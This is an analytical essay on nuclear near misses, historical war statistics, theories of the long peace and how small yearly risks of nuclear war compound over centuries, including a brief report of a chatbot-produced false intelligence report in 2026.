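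Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet satellite warning centre on the night of 25 to 26 September 1983. His computers indicated one American missile launch and then four more. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad. If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors would have alerted Yuri Andropov and other Soviet leaders. According to Arms Control Wonk (2019), those leaders were convinced that Ronald Reagan's government meant to fight and win a nuclear war. Petrov reported a malfunction because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and he distrusted the new satellites. The false alarm was caused by sunlight reflected from high clouds.

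The nuclear security expert Bruce Blair, quoted in Nautilus, called the 1983 false alarm the closest the world has come to accidental nuclear war. He may be right, though Petrov had no power to launch anything. A more obedient officer would have passed on a warning of five missiles, and his superiors would soon have noticed that the ground radars detected none. The 1983 alarm is more frightening than the 1979 one because of the superiors' state of mind. When a new American radar in Greenland reported the rising moon as a Soviet attack in 1960, with a stated certainty of 99.9%, NORAD doubted it partly because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was visiting New York that day. In 1983 the political background made an attack seem more plausible.

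### Able Archer and the Norwegian rocket

Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, from 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters simulated a nuclear attack. Soviet intelligence watched closely in case the exercise was cover for a real attack. According to Baum and colleagues, the Soviets moved leaders to a bunker and put nuclear bombers on runway alert. The obvious response was for American forces to raise their own alert, which would have seemed to confirm Soviet fears. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, learned of the Soviet activity and advised against responding, and the exercise ended on schedule.

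The Claremont Review of Books' *Nuclear Autumn* ranks autumn 1983 as the time between the Cuban missile crisis and the war in Ukraine when the world came closest to nuclear war. Researchers are still studying how close it came. A government might put a bomber on a runway because it is about to strike, or as an easy precaution against an attack it thinks unlikely. Perroots did not know how worried the Soviet leaders were, so if the danger was great, his decision was partly lucky.

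On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar operators like a missile from an American submarine, possibly one meant to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews, much as Washington's notice about depth charges never reached the Soviet submarine B-59 in 1962. Within minutes, the operators saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

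Baum and colleagues' claim that Russia nearly launched nuclear weapons that day seems too strong. The alarm went further up the chain of command than in any other known case, but the radars were tracking a single object, relations with the United States were fairly good, and there is little sign that Yeltsin was inclined to fire.

### Incidents since 2022

In autumn 2022, the danger was that Russia would use nuclear weapons deliberately, rather than in response to a false alarm. Bunn (2026), in the Harvard lecture *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, groups this episode with the Cuban missile crisis. By his account, American agencies estimated a 50% chance that Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Bob Woodward gives the trigger as the encirclement of Russian troops in Kherson. The Kherson region borders Crimea, so both may describe the same assessment.

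Either way, the 50% estimate applied only if Ukraine made such an advance. If the agencies had thought there was a one-in-five chance of that, the overall chance of nuclear use would have been 10%. Russia pulled its troops out of the city of Kherson that November before Ukraine could trap them, and no Ukrainian army reached Crimea, so nobody can check whether 50% was a good estimate.

In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Bunn calls it the first large-scale air combat, with missile and drone strikes, between nuclear-armed states, and some of the strikes went deeper into the other country's territory than any in fifty years. Each side had to guess whether the other's dual-use missiles carried nuclear warheads. A ceasefire ended the fighting, and neither side is known to have readied a nuclear weapon. Pakistan may have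 gone further in the 1999 Kargil war, also fought over Kashmir, when it reportedly took nuclear weapons out of storage, although General Pervez Musharraf later wrote that it had no working means of delivering them.

The best-documented incident of 2026 came during the American war with Iran. In the spring, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) reports that armed Americans prepared to board the ship and military planes were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked into the intelligence and found that an analyst had written the report with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The account is based on four anonymous sources.

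Nothing suggests that anyone considered using nuclear weapons. The near miss was a clash at sea between two nuclear powers. Such a clash is an early step on a path like the one Hellman traced for Cuba, but most would go no further. Later in the year, hackers sent false warnings of nuclear attack through public alert apps in Ukraine and Russia, according to The National's *Fake alerts warn of nuclear attack after Ukraine and Russian systems hacked* (2026). That incident was even further from nuclear use, because the apps tell civilians to take shelter and have no role in military early warning.

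### Sixty incidents and fourteen ways to start a war

To classify such cases, Baum and colleagues divide the ways a nuclear war could start into two branches. They define nuclear war as one state attacking another with nuclear weapons. In the first branch, a state knows that it is not under nuclear attack and chooses to strike first. It may do so during a war of its own, a proxy war (in which it only supports states without nuclear weapons) or a crisis without fighting. Each of these can escalate on purpose or against the wishes of both sides, which makes six scenarios. In the second branch, a state wrongly believes that a nuclear attack on it has begun. Four of these scenarios involve a real nuclear explosion that was not an act of war, and four involve false alarms.

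| How the war could start | An incident in the dataset |
|---|---|
| Direct war, deliberate escalation | Kargil war, 1999 |
| Proxy war, deliberate escalation | Korean War, 1950–51 |
| Crisis, deliberate escalation | Berlin, 1961 |
| Direct war, unintended escalation | Israeli attack on the American ship *Liberty*, 1967 |
| Proxy war, unintended escalation | None found |
| Crisis, unintended escalation | B-59, 1962 |
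| Unauthorised explosion of a state's weapon | Soviet coup attempt, 1991 |
| Explosion of a bomb built by a non-state group | Aum Shinrikyo's plan to mine uranium, 1992 |
| Accidental explosion at home | Bomber crash at Goldsboro, North Carolina, 1961 |
| Accidental explosion abroad | None found |
| Military exercise mistaken for an attack | Able Archer, 1983 |
| Other event mistaken for an attack | Norwegian rocket, 1995 |
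| Human error in a warning system | NORAD training tape, 1979 |
| Equipment fault in a warning system | Faulty chip, 1980 |

One of the two gaps looks like an oversight. In 1966 an American bomber broke up over Palomares in Spain and dropped four hydrogen bombs, none of which produced a nuclear explosion. The dataset also lists a 1968 bomber crash at Thule as an accident at home, although Thule is in Greenland.

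Nearly half of the 60 incidents are wars and crises in which a government might have chosen to use nuclear weapons, so the false alarms that dominate popular accounts are only part of the danger. In 1961, for example, Kennedy's officials drew up a detailed plan to destroy the Soviet Union's second-strike capability by hitting 1,077 targets. Kennedy instead had a deputy give a speech about American nuclear superiority.

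The incidents in the dataset range in seriousness from the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which it counts as the only actual nuclear war, to an attempt by the Islamic State to buy "red mercury", a nuclear material that does not exist. Baum and colleagues decline to rate how close each incident came to war, because that depends on fine points of historical interpretation on which specialists disagree.

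One way to describe how close a near miss came to nuclear war is to compare a state's inclination to use nuclear weapons with the threshold that inclination would have to cross. Outsiders cannot observe either one. Closeness can also differ between officers on the same submarine. Aboard the Soviet B-59 during the Cuban Missile Crisis, Savitsky may have crossed his threshold while Arkhipov stayed well below his.

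The dataset also probably overrepresents American incidents, because the United States is relatively open about its mistakes. Lewis and colleagues warn that the known cases may be a small fraction of the total, and that the shortage of known incidents in China and North Korea is not evidence that those countries have had none.

### Luck or good safeguards?

Lewis and colleagues examined 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 and concluded that the world has been lucky. They argue that individuals prevented the use of nuclear weapons several times, often by disobeying instructions, and that nobody can count on the next person to do the same.

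The political scientist Scott Sagan had argued along similar lines in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents in the American nuclear forces. *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* (Toton and Scouras, 2019) retells one of his cases. In August 1962 the crew of a bomber carrying at least three hydrogen bombs made a small navigation error over Alaska, flew about 1,300 miles without noticing, and came within 300 miles of Soviet airspace before a ground radar station caught the mistake. Sagan's larger worry was that safety measures can combine to cause new accidents. The bomber that crashed at Thule was there partly to watch the early-warning radar nearby. If that radar's alarm system had malfunctioned in the crash, it could have reported a nuclear explosion.

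Tertrais (2017) states the opposite view most strongly in *“On the brink”—really?*, which reviews 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents. He finds that the people in charge of nuclear weapons were, with rare exceptions, careful and responsible, and that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". The Pentagon also judged itself favorably after the Cuban missile crisis. Its review, which Toton and Scouras quote, praised "an exemplary degree of professional competence and skill".

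The two sides often draw different conclusions from the same people's actions. Tertrais thinks an officer who doubts an alarm shows that the system works, because it puts sensible people in such posts. Lewis and colleagues emphasize that Petrov broke the rules, which they think a good system wouldn't require. The disagreement comes down to how many other officers would have done what Petrov did, which nobody has tested. The safeguard was sound if 99 out of 100 would have, but if only half would have, the world was lucky.

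The overall risk of nuclear war depends heavily on how close each near miss came. Suppose there were 20 serious incidents in 80 years, each with the same independent chance *c* of ending in nuclear war. The chance of at least one war is then 1 − (1 − *c*)^20.

| Chance of war in each incident | Chance of at least one war in 80 years | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 18% | 0.25% |
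| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.0025% |

If each incident had a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war, the yearly risk would be about the same as the experts' median forecast of 0.24%, but if the chance were 0.01%, the risk would be a hundred times lower. The list of incidents is the same in both cases, so we can't determine from it alone which figure to believe.

The absence of war after these incidents does not settle the matter either. Twenty incidents without a war are enough to reject, with 95% confidence, an average chance of war above about 14% per incident. Sixty would lower that limit only to about 5%, and both the Lewis and the Tertrais positions are compatible with a chance well below that.

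Some incidents were also far riskier than others, and the worst one can outweigh all the rest. If 19 of the 20 had a 0.01% chance of ending in war and one had a 10% chance, the total risk would be about 10%, nearly all from that one. Tertrais is probably right that most technical alarms, including those of 1979 and 1980, were far from war. But this lowers the total risk very little if he is wrong about October 1962, when several incidents happened within days of one another and leaders already expected the worst.

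Being too confident either way carries some danger. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, finds it sobering that Kennedy chose a confrontation while believing the chance of war was so high. *The unbearable lightness of luck*, an article on overconfidence in nuclear crises, raises the concern that leaders who read the same history as proof that crises are controllable may risk more of them. But the Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* points out that historians still disagree about what caused the First World War, so nobody should claim to know why a thermonuclear war never happened, which leaves luck unproved along with other explanations.

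### What survivors can learn from having survived

Another difficulty is that only survivors can study the record. Suppose that 1,000 worlds have a yearly risk of nuclear war of 0.05%, another 1,000 have a yearly risk of 1%, and any nuclear war kills everybody. After 80 years, about 960 of the safer worlds and 450 of the more dangerous ones still have people. Historians in all of these worlds see 80 years without a nuclear war, whatever the risk was, so according to this argument they can't learn anything about the risk from the record. Baum and colleagues, citing work by Milan Ćirković and others, conclude that because of this observer selection effect, the true risk is higher than the historical frequency suggests.

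Near misses suffer much less from this problem, because they leave witnesses. If each incident has a 1% chance of leaving no survivors, those who do survive will find on average 99% as many harmless incidents as they would if none could be fatal. The count is therefore a fairly good guide to how often incidents happen, but a poor guide to how deadly they are. Survivors who find 20 incidents might live in a world that produces about 20 every 80 years, almost all harmless, or in one that produces 40, half of them fatal. To tell which, they have to study how far each incident went and how many independent checks remained.

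Critics of the selection argument reply that survival is evidence that the risk is low. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces fifty marksmen and finds that they have all missed. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, 68% of the 1,410 worlds that still have people in them are the safer kind, so a survivor who knows nothing else should think the risk is probably low.

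A problem with this reply is that counting survivors across imaginary worlds also seems to favour any theory that implies more people exist, however weak the other evidence for it. But somebody who was already alive in 1945 can avoid this problem. They knew they existed, faced an uncertain future and survived, which looks like ordinary evidence that the danger was not extreme.

The selection effect also applies in full only to a war that leaves nobody to study it. A nuclear war that killed 10 million people, or even a billion, would leave billions of others who knew it had happened. The absence of any such war since 1945 is therefore still strong evidence against a yearly risk as high as 10%.

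## Has war between great powers become rarer, and could it fade away?

Nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years, but the longer record of wars between great powers gives some idea of how often armed rivals fight. Levy (2014), *War in the modern great power system*, first published in 1983, covers these wars from 1495 to 1975. In most years of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, at least two great powers were at war with each other. The nineteenth century was exceptionally peaceful. Levy found that war was most likely to start while another war was under way, and that this effect ended when the other war did. He also found no sign that fighting one war made people reluctant to fight the next, which counts against the idea that memories of 1945 keep the peace today.

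### Six wars or seven

Between 1815 and 1945, great powers fought each other in six major wars: the Crimean War, which Britain and France joined in 1854; France against Austria in 1859; Prussia against Austria in 1866; France against Prussia in 1870; and the two world wars. Since 1945 they have fought one such war or none, depending on whether the Korean War counts.

Chinese troops entered the Korean War in late 1950 and fought the Americans until the armistice of 1953. Historians who regard China as a great power from the communist victory of 1949 date the long peace from 1953. Here, however, a great power means a state that can fight any other on roughly equal terms. China in 1950 could hold the Americans near its own border but could not have threatened the United States itself, so by this definition the Korean War was not a great-power war and the peace began in 1945. Soviet pilots also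 secretly fought American pilots over Korea, and Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969, but both episodes fell below the usual threshold for a war of 1,000 battle deaths.

Whether the Korean War counts as a great-power war is disputed, and the answer has a large effect on the statistics. If six wars fell at random over the 211 years from 1815 to 2026, the chance that all six would come before 1945 is about 5%. If Korea is a seventh, the chance that no more than one would come after 1945 is about 18%. Many researchers would take a 5% chance as a hint that something had changed, but few would read 18% that way.

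Even the 5% may make the long peace look more remarkable than it is, because there are now fewer great powers. Europe usually had five in the nineteenth century, which makes ten pairs. The United States and the Soviet Union made only one pair, and with China there have been three since 1964. At the old rate of wars per pair, we would expect about one great-power war since 1945, and the chance of none would be nearly 40%. This calculation is crude, since pairs do not go to war independently, as both world wars showed. It also leaves out Britain, France, Germany and Japan, which no longer count as great powers but could have fought one another and have not.

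The working paper *Great Power Warfare and the Decline of War Question* (2025) extends Levy's data to the present for western Europe and finds a sustained fall in the frequency of great-power war there, starting well before 1945. Nuclear weapons therefore cannot have started the decline, though they may have prolonged it. The paper also warns against assuming that the same has happened in the rest of the world.

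### Random wars with no typical size

Six or seven cases are too few for most statistical methods, so researchers usually study all wars between states. The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson found that the starting dates of wars from 1820 to 1945 looked like a Poisson process, in which the chance of a new war is the same every year, however long peace has lasted. The sizes of the wars followed a power law, so very large wars were rare, but much less rare than they would be under a bell curve.

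*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested both patterns on 95 wars from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War, the most widely used dataset. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. Among the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the probability of a war with *x* deaths was proportional to *x*^(−1.53). A war that reaches a given size therefore has a 10^(−0.53), or about 30%, chance of reaching ten times that size. Of the wars that kill at least 10,000 soldiers, nearly a third kill at least 100,000, and nearly a third of those kill at least a million. With an exponent this low, the average size of a war doesn't converge as more wars are counted, because a single very large war can change it drastically. Decades of small wars are therefore weak evidence that large ones have become less likely.

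Clauset called a war large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, about one every six years, and only five from 1940 to 2003, about one every thirteen. To see whether chance alone could explain the difference, he kept the starting date of every war and gave each one a size drawn at random from the real sizes. In 62% of these simulated histories, some 64-year stretch was at least as quiet as 1940 to 2003. If large wars continued at the slower rate, it would take about another hundred years to distinguish the long peace clearly from chance. Even with no large wars at all, it would take only a few decades less. Clauset first published this result in 2018, and he told Nautilus that the wait could be 100 to 140 years, though data on who fought, where and why might shorten it.

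The 62% comes from a rather lenient test, because a quiet stretch anywhere in the 181 years counts. People who believe in the long peace had a reason to expect a change in the 1940s, when nuclear weapons appeared, so they did not need to search the record for the quietest period. If 24 large wars fell at random over those 181 years, the chance that five or fewer would fall in the last 64 is about 10%. That is still not convincing evidence of a change, but it casts much more doubt than the 62% does on the view that nothing changed.

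Clauset's model, which assumes that the risk of war stays constant, gives a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, about 16.6 million. Such a war would occur once every 161 years on average, which is a chance of roughly 0.6% a year. The model doesn't account for nuclear weapons, which might make such a war less likely to start but would make it far deadlier if it did.

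Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, use a much longer record, from the year 60 to 2015. In the version in Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), they concentrate on conflicts with more than 50,000 deaths and allow for errors in old casualty figures. They find no decline in the risk, and no sign that the length of one gap between huge conflicts helps predict the next gap. They also argue that historical averages understate the danger. If one war in a thousand years kills more people than all the others together, most centuries will look much safer than they were. But their dataset is unpublished, and ancient death tolls are often little better than guesses.

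### Willingness to fight and the chance of escalation

Counts of wars mix states' willingness to fight with their opportunities to do so. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller told National Geographic that he wanted to allow for opportunity and so measure willingness. In *Only the Dead* (2019), he found that the rate at which states started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War and then fell by more than half, according to a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019). He linked such changes to the international order of the time, the arrangements by which leading states manage their relations. The Mershon Center, where he worked, reported that he thought luck could explain any apparent decline, which seems to go further than these figures support.

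Braumoeller found no comparable fall in how deadly wars become. His laboratory's page *Trends in International Warfare* reports that the chance of an extremely lethal war is no lower today than in the 1930s. *Is War Less Deadly?* points out that his test depends on the assumption that war sizes follow a power law. He also had few large wars since 1945 to test.

*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) used yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 to study how wars grow. Large wars became large because the fighting escalated. They did not usually begin with intense fighting, and they were not unusually long. In each further year of a conflict, yearly deaths had about a 10% chance of roughly doubling and a 1% chance of rising tenfold or more. Very large civil wars tended to become less intense, but wars between states showed no such tendency.

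The evidence on wars between states is thin because it comes from only 97 year-to-year changes in 18 conflicts. To reproduce the sizes of interstate wars since 1823, Clauset and colleagues had to adapt their civil-war model by making the first year twenty times deadlier and letting escalation happen twice a year. Still, the finding matters for great powers because a long peace could come from fewer wars starting or from wars staying small, and these data give little reason to expect a war between large states to stay small once it has begun.

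### Evidence for a break around 1950

In 1990 the political scientist John Mueller wrote that war was apparently becoming obsolete in the developed world. Braumoeller thought a war deadlier than either world war could well happen within his readers' lifetimes. Spagat quotes both in *The Decline of Conventional War* (2023). The best-known case for Mueller's side is *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), in which the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence of nearly every kind has declined. Pinker did not predict permanent peace. He discussed how the sizes of wars follow a power law, and warned that an enormous war was very unlikely but not astronomically so. In a review of Braumoeller's *Only the Dead*, Spagat complains that the book attacks a claim of steady decline, whereas Pinker described a jagged decline that could reverse.

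Pinker measured war deaths as a share of the population. Clauset objects that this in effect assumes a war in Yemen should kill more people when Canada's population grows. World population has risen so fast that almost any series of wars will appear to shrink by this measure. Defenders of the measure compare it with murder rates. India has more murders than El Salvador, but in 2018 a person in El Salvador was over sixteen times as likely to be murdered. Death counts and death rates are both legitimate measures, but the rate, though a good guide to an individual's danger, is a poor guide to whether two great powers will fight.

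Statisticians have also tested whether and when the pattern changed. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) examined the same 95 wars as Clauset and found 1950 the most likely turning point. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, but that the difference in deaths before and after was clear. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan and colleagues (2019) also found a break around 1950, along with one around 1910 and possibly others. In *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, Van Weezel (2020) put the probability that the risk of dying in battle fell after 1947 at 66% or more.

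*Pi-Change* (2026), the latest of these searches, introduces an algorithm that accepts prior beliefs about when a change occurred. With 1914 and 1939 entered as likely dates, the results supported a decline in the deadliness of large conflicts over the past 80 years. This is a useful check on the method but weak independent evidence, because the algorithm was given those dates in advance.

Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel argue in *After the Hemoclysm* that flawed data have misled people. Before the First World War, the Correlates of War dataset includes an interstate war only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. It therefore lists no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, which makes the nineteenth century look far too peaceful. They instead used Project Mars, a list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 that each killed at least 500 people on the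 battlefield.

In that list, an average of 1.34 wars began each year up to 1950. At the same rate, about 82 would have begun from 1951 to 2011, but only 49 did. If the rate had not changed, the probability of 49 or fewer would be below one in 10,000. For wars above the median of 4,178 deaths, the probability of so few is about 3%. The evidence of a decline is weaker if the earlier period covers only 1900 to 1950, which raises the probability for wars of all sizes to 7%.

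The decline disappears for the largest wars, which matter most to anyone worried about war between great powers. Project Mars lists ten wars with more than 100,000 battle deaths between 1800 and 1950 and four between 1951 and 2011, or about one every fifteen years in both periods. The rate did halve compared with 1900 to 1950, which had seven of the ten. Whether the largest wars have become rarer therefore depends on whether the period that included the two world wars was normal or exceptional.

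A test that finds no change may have missed one. Spagat and colleagues calculate that even for wars above the median size, a test like theirs would miss a 30% slowdown more than half the time. For very large wars, it could miss a much bigger change. Battle deaths are also an imperfect measure, because better medicine now saves many soldiers who would once have died. None of these datasets runs late enough to include Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

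There is good evidence that conventional wars of all sizes have started less often since 1950, and fairly good evidence that war among western European powers was already declining before then. No one knows whether the largest wars have become less likely, and statistics alone will probably not settle the question this century.

### What may have kept the peace

How long the peace will last depends on its causes, and five explanations are common. Nuclear deterrence fits the timing well. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and soon afterwards the superpowers began to put avoiding war with each other above almost everything else. Spagat and colleagues emphasise the lesson of Korea, where each side tried to conquer the other's half and failed after terrible losses. If deterrence is the main cause, the peace could last as long as second-strike forces do. But it would never become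 safer over time, and one failure of deterrence could kill more people than the wars it had prevented.

The statistical evidence that trade prevents war by making it too expensive is mixed, and Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* revisits an earlier study of trade and deadly disputes, looking at full-scale wars instead, and finds no effect. Wars are so rare that this test might miss a modest benefit. Even if trade helps, it may help least when war is most likely, because governments that expect a war can find other suppliers first.

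Established democracies have hardly ever fought one another. This is one of the strongest regularities in the study of war, although democracies were scarce before 1945 and many have been American allies since. It offers little reassurance about today's great powers, because neither China nor Russia is a democracy. Over centuries, both could become democracies, and the United States could stop being one.

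Many people also think that conquest has lost its legitimacy. Lebow, in *The Past and Future of War*, compiled wars since 1648 and concluded that rising and dominant powers fought more often for standing than for security or wealth. War used to raise a state's standing and now often lowers it, so he expects war among leading powers to decline steeply. This explanation is the most hopeful because ideas can outlast a balance of forces. Slavery, for example, was legal in most of the world for thousands of years and is now illegal nearly everywhere. But the norm against conquest has to survive violations. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and claimed four more Ukrainian regions in 2022, and it has kept most of what it took.

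The last explanation is American dominance: the United States is so strong that other states do not challenge it. This fits the fall in new conflicts after the Cold War better than the Cold War itself, when two superpowers went forty years without fighting each other. If this explanation is right, the danger should grow as China catches up. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen cases in 500 years in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, and twelve led to war. But three of the four peaceful cases come from the twentieth century, so the 500-year average may be a poor guide. Lebow's data also do not support the theory that such shifts in power cause wars.

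These causes probably overlap, which makes the peace more stable than any one of them would alone, but also makes it hard to know which could safely disappear. Most depend on conditions that could change within a few decades.

### How France and Germany stopped expecting war

The best reason to think war can end without an enforcer is that it already has between some old enemies. *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957), by the political scientist Karl Deutsch and his colleagues, calls such a group a security community, whose members are confident they will settle their disputes without fighting. Sometimes the members merge under one government, as the American states did, but more often they stay independent, like Norway and Sweden. Deutsch found this looser kind easier to create and maintain. A merger can even make things worse, as the American Civil War shows.

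Deutsch thought three conditions were essential for the looser kind. The members' main political values must be compatible, each government must be able to respond quickly and peacefully to the others' needs, and each must be able to predict how the others will behave. The members may keep large armies, but they stop preparing to use them against each other.

In May 1950, after France and Germany had fought three wars in seventy years, the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting their coal and steel under a joint authority. Coal and steel were essential for making weapons, so under the plan neither country could easily rearm in secret. Schuman said it would make war "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Four other countries joined them in signing the treaty in 1951.

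The Saar, a coal region that France had detached from Germany after the Second World War, was a harder test. Its voters rejected a plan for a separate European status in 1955, and France let the region join West Germany in 1957. A 1963 treaty committed the two governments to regular meetings and set up youth exchanges that have since involved millions of people. France has nuclear weapons and Germany has none, yet Germany does not arm itself against a French attack. In 2025 Friedrich Merz, who became chancellor that year, called for talks about extending French and British nuclear protection to Germany.

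One objection is that outside powers enforced the peace between France and Germany. The Allies had defeated, occupied and divided Germany, American troops stayed for decades, and the Soviet Union gave the French and West Germans a common enemy. Without all this, Schuman's plan might well have failed. The French parliament rejected a joint European army in 1954, and West Germany joined the US-led NATO the following year.

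But a peace that needed outside help to begin may last without it. The occupation of Germany is over, the Soviet Union is gone, and hardly anyone thinks France and Germany would fight if the last American soldiers went home. Other pairs of countries made peace without an outside power forcing them to. Britain and the United States fought in 1812 and came close to fighting again several times, and the American army still had a plan for war against the British Empire around 1930. Argentina and Brazil both had secret nuclear programmes. They began to cooperate in 1980 while generals ruled both countries, which shows that the process can start between dictatorships, and in 1991 they created a joint agency to inspect each other's facilities.

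### Could Washington, Beijing and Moscow do the same?

China and Russia fought on their border in 1969, when both already had nuclear weapons, but they had settled the whole border by 2008 and now cooperate closely. This is evidence that two authoritarian great powers can resolve a dangerous dispute without anyone to enforce the settlement. It is less clear that they form a security community, since much of their friendship depends on a shared rival and either government could change course with little warning.

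The United States does not meet Deutsch's conditions with either China or Russia. Both countries' leaders see American support for democracy abroad as a threat to their own survival, so the values that matter most conflict. Communication is also poor, and secrecy about forces and decisions makes each government hard for the others to predict. The Shenzhen declaration set up nothing like the coal and steel authority. A modern equivalent of that authority might be joint oversight of missile and warhead factories, which none of the three countries has offered.

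Taiwan is a harder problem than the Saar was. France could give up the Saar because a friendly West Germany was worth more to it than the coal. The Chinese government treats unification as a matter of national identity, and most of Taiwan's roughly 23 million people, who have their own elected government, do not want to live under Beijing's. Any settlement would have to satisfy them as well as China and the United States.

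More trade and travel would probably help prevent war, but they are not enough. Before 2014, Russians and Ukrainians had close family ties, a widely shared language, heavy trade and a treaty of friendship that recognised their border, yet Russia still invaded. Such contact may reduce hatred between peoples without restraining a leader who rejects the other state's independence.

Centuries are long enough for these obstacles to disappear. Hardly anyone in 1913 would have predicted the present relationship between France and Germany, and today's governments in Washington, Beijing and Moscow will not last forever. But security communities can also dissolve, and lasting peace among three great powers requires all three pairs to stay friendly at the same time. If India became a fourth great power, there would be six pairs. France and Germany took about twenty years to reconcile after a catastrophic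 war, while Britain and the United States took more than a century without one. Rivals who began reconciling now might have to rely on deterrence for generations before they could safely stop preparing to fight each other.

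## What does a small yearly risk add up to over centuries?

Rivals who need generations to reconcile must avoid war for that long, and a risk that looks small in one year may add up to a large one over a few hundred. In 1996 the Canberra Commission, which the Australian government had set up to study nuclear disarmament, wrote that the idea that nuclear weapons could be kept forever and never used "defies credibility". Persbo (2024), in *Atomic Horizons*, quotes this judgment and uses a short formula to attach probabilities to it.

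### The compounding formula

Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is *p* in every year, whatever happened in the years before. The chance of getting through one year without a war is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting through two is (1 − *p*)², and for *T* years it is (1 − *p*)^*T*. The chance of at least one war in *T* years is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*

| Yearly risk | 100 years | 500 years | 1,000 years | War becomes more likely than not after |
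|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5% | 22% | 39% | 1,386 years |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 693 years |
| 0.25% | 22% | 71% | 92% | 277 years |
| 1% | 63% | 99.3% | 99.996% | 69 years |

The first row corresponds to the superforecasters' median for a nuclear catastrophe, the third is close to the experts' median, and the last is Hellman's estimate for a full-scale war.

Over short periods, multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years gives roughly the right probability. For example, a yearly risk of 0.05% comes to about 5% over 100 years. Over long periods the method fails, since a yearly risk of 0.25% comes to 250% over 1,000 years, and a probability can't exceed 100%. The 250% means that 2.5 wars would happen on average if the risk stayed the same after each one. The risk would probably change, because the survivors of a first nuclear war might disarm or have no industry left to build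 missiles.

People are bad at working out in their heads how a small yearly risk adds up, and even specialists round the results loosely. Hellman, in *Rethinking National Security*, describes a risk of 1 in 500 a year as close to 1 in 6 over an eighty-year life, the odds in Russian roulette, but it is nearer 1 in 7. Persbo took a yearly risk of 0.092% from interim results of the 2024 expert survey and gave the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 as 1 in 20, but that yearly risk adds up to about 1 in 15. Both errors are small compared with the uncertainty about the yearly risk.

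Over a century, the optimists' estimate implies a 5% chance of catastrophe and the pessimists' implies 63%. Over a thousand years, even the optimists' 0.05% a year adds up to a chance of nearly 40%. That annual figure is reassuring only to someone who is thinking about their own lifetime or expects the risk to fall.

The table also rests on two strong assumptions, that we know the yearly risk and that it stays the same for a thousand years, despite unforeseeable changes in governments, weapons and borders. Dropping them can change the answer a great deal.

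### When nobody knows the yearly risk

Suppose the true risk is either 0.1% or 1% a year, and the two are equally likely. The chance of war within 1,000 years is then about 82%, the average of the table's entries for 0.1% and 1%. Averaging the yearly risks first and then compounding the result, 0.55%, would give 99.6%. That is too high because there is a 50% chance that the risk is only 0.1% in every one of those years.

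Survival is then evidence of safety, as with the prisoner whom fifty marksmen missed. Here, people who had come through 500 peaceful years could be about 99% confident that the yearly risk was 0.1%. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) studies the general pattern, in which things that have lasted a long time tend to last longer still. He shows that this can happen even if the things themselves are not getting any sturdier. For example, a lump of radioactive material with an unknown rate of decay does not change as the hours pass, but an observer who sees no decay has growing reason to think that the rate is low.

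A fuller calculation allows for every possible rate. It starts with the Jeffreys prior, a standard assumption for an unknown rate λ, which gives each rate a weight of λ^(−1/2) and so favours low ones. It then multiplies that weight by e^(−81λ), the probability of no nuclear war between states in the 81 years since 1945. The result is a gamma distribution with shape 0.5. Its average is 0.5/81, or 0.62% a year, and its median is 0.28%. The 90% range runs from 0.002% to 2.4%, a thousandfold spread, because 81 years is too short a record to estimate the rate precisely.

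Averaged over this whole distribution, the chance of no war in the next *T* years is the square root of 81/(81 + *T*).

| Period | Chance of war, rate uncertain | Chance of war if the rate were known to be 0.62% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 33% | 46% |
| 500 years | 63% | 95% |
| 1,000 years | 73% | 99.8% |

If the next century passes without a nuclear war, the average estimate of the yearly risk will drop from 0.62% to 0.28%, and the chance of war in the following century will be 20% instead of 33%. People would then have reason to feel safer, even if no government had done anything to reduce the risk.

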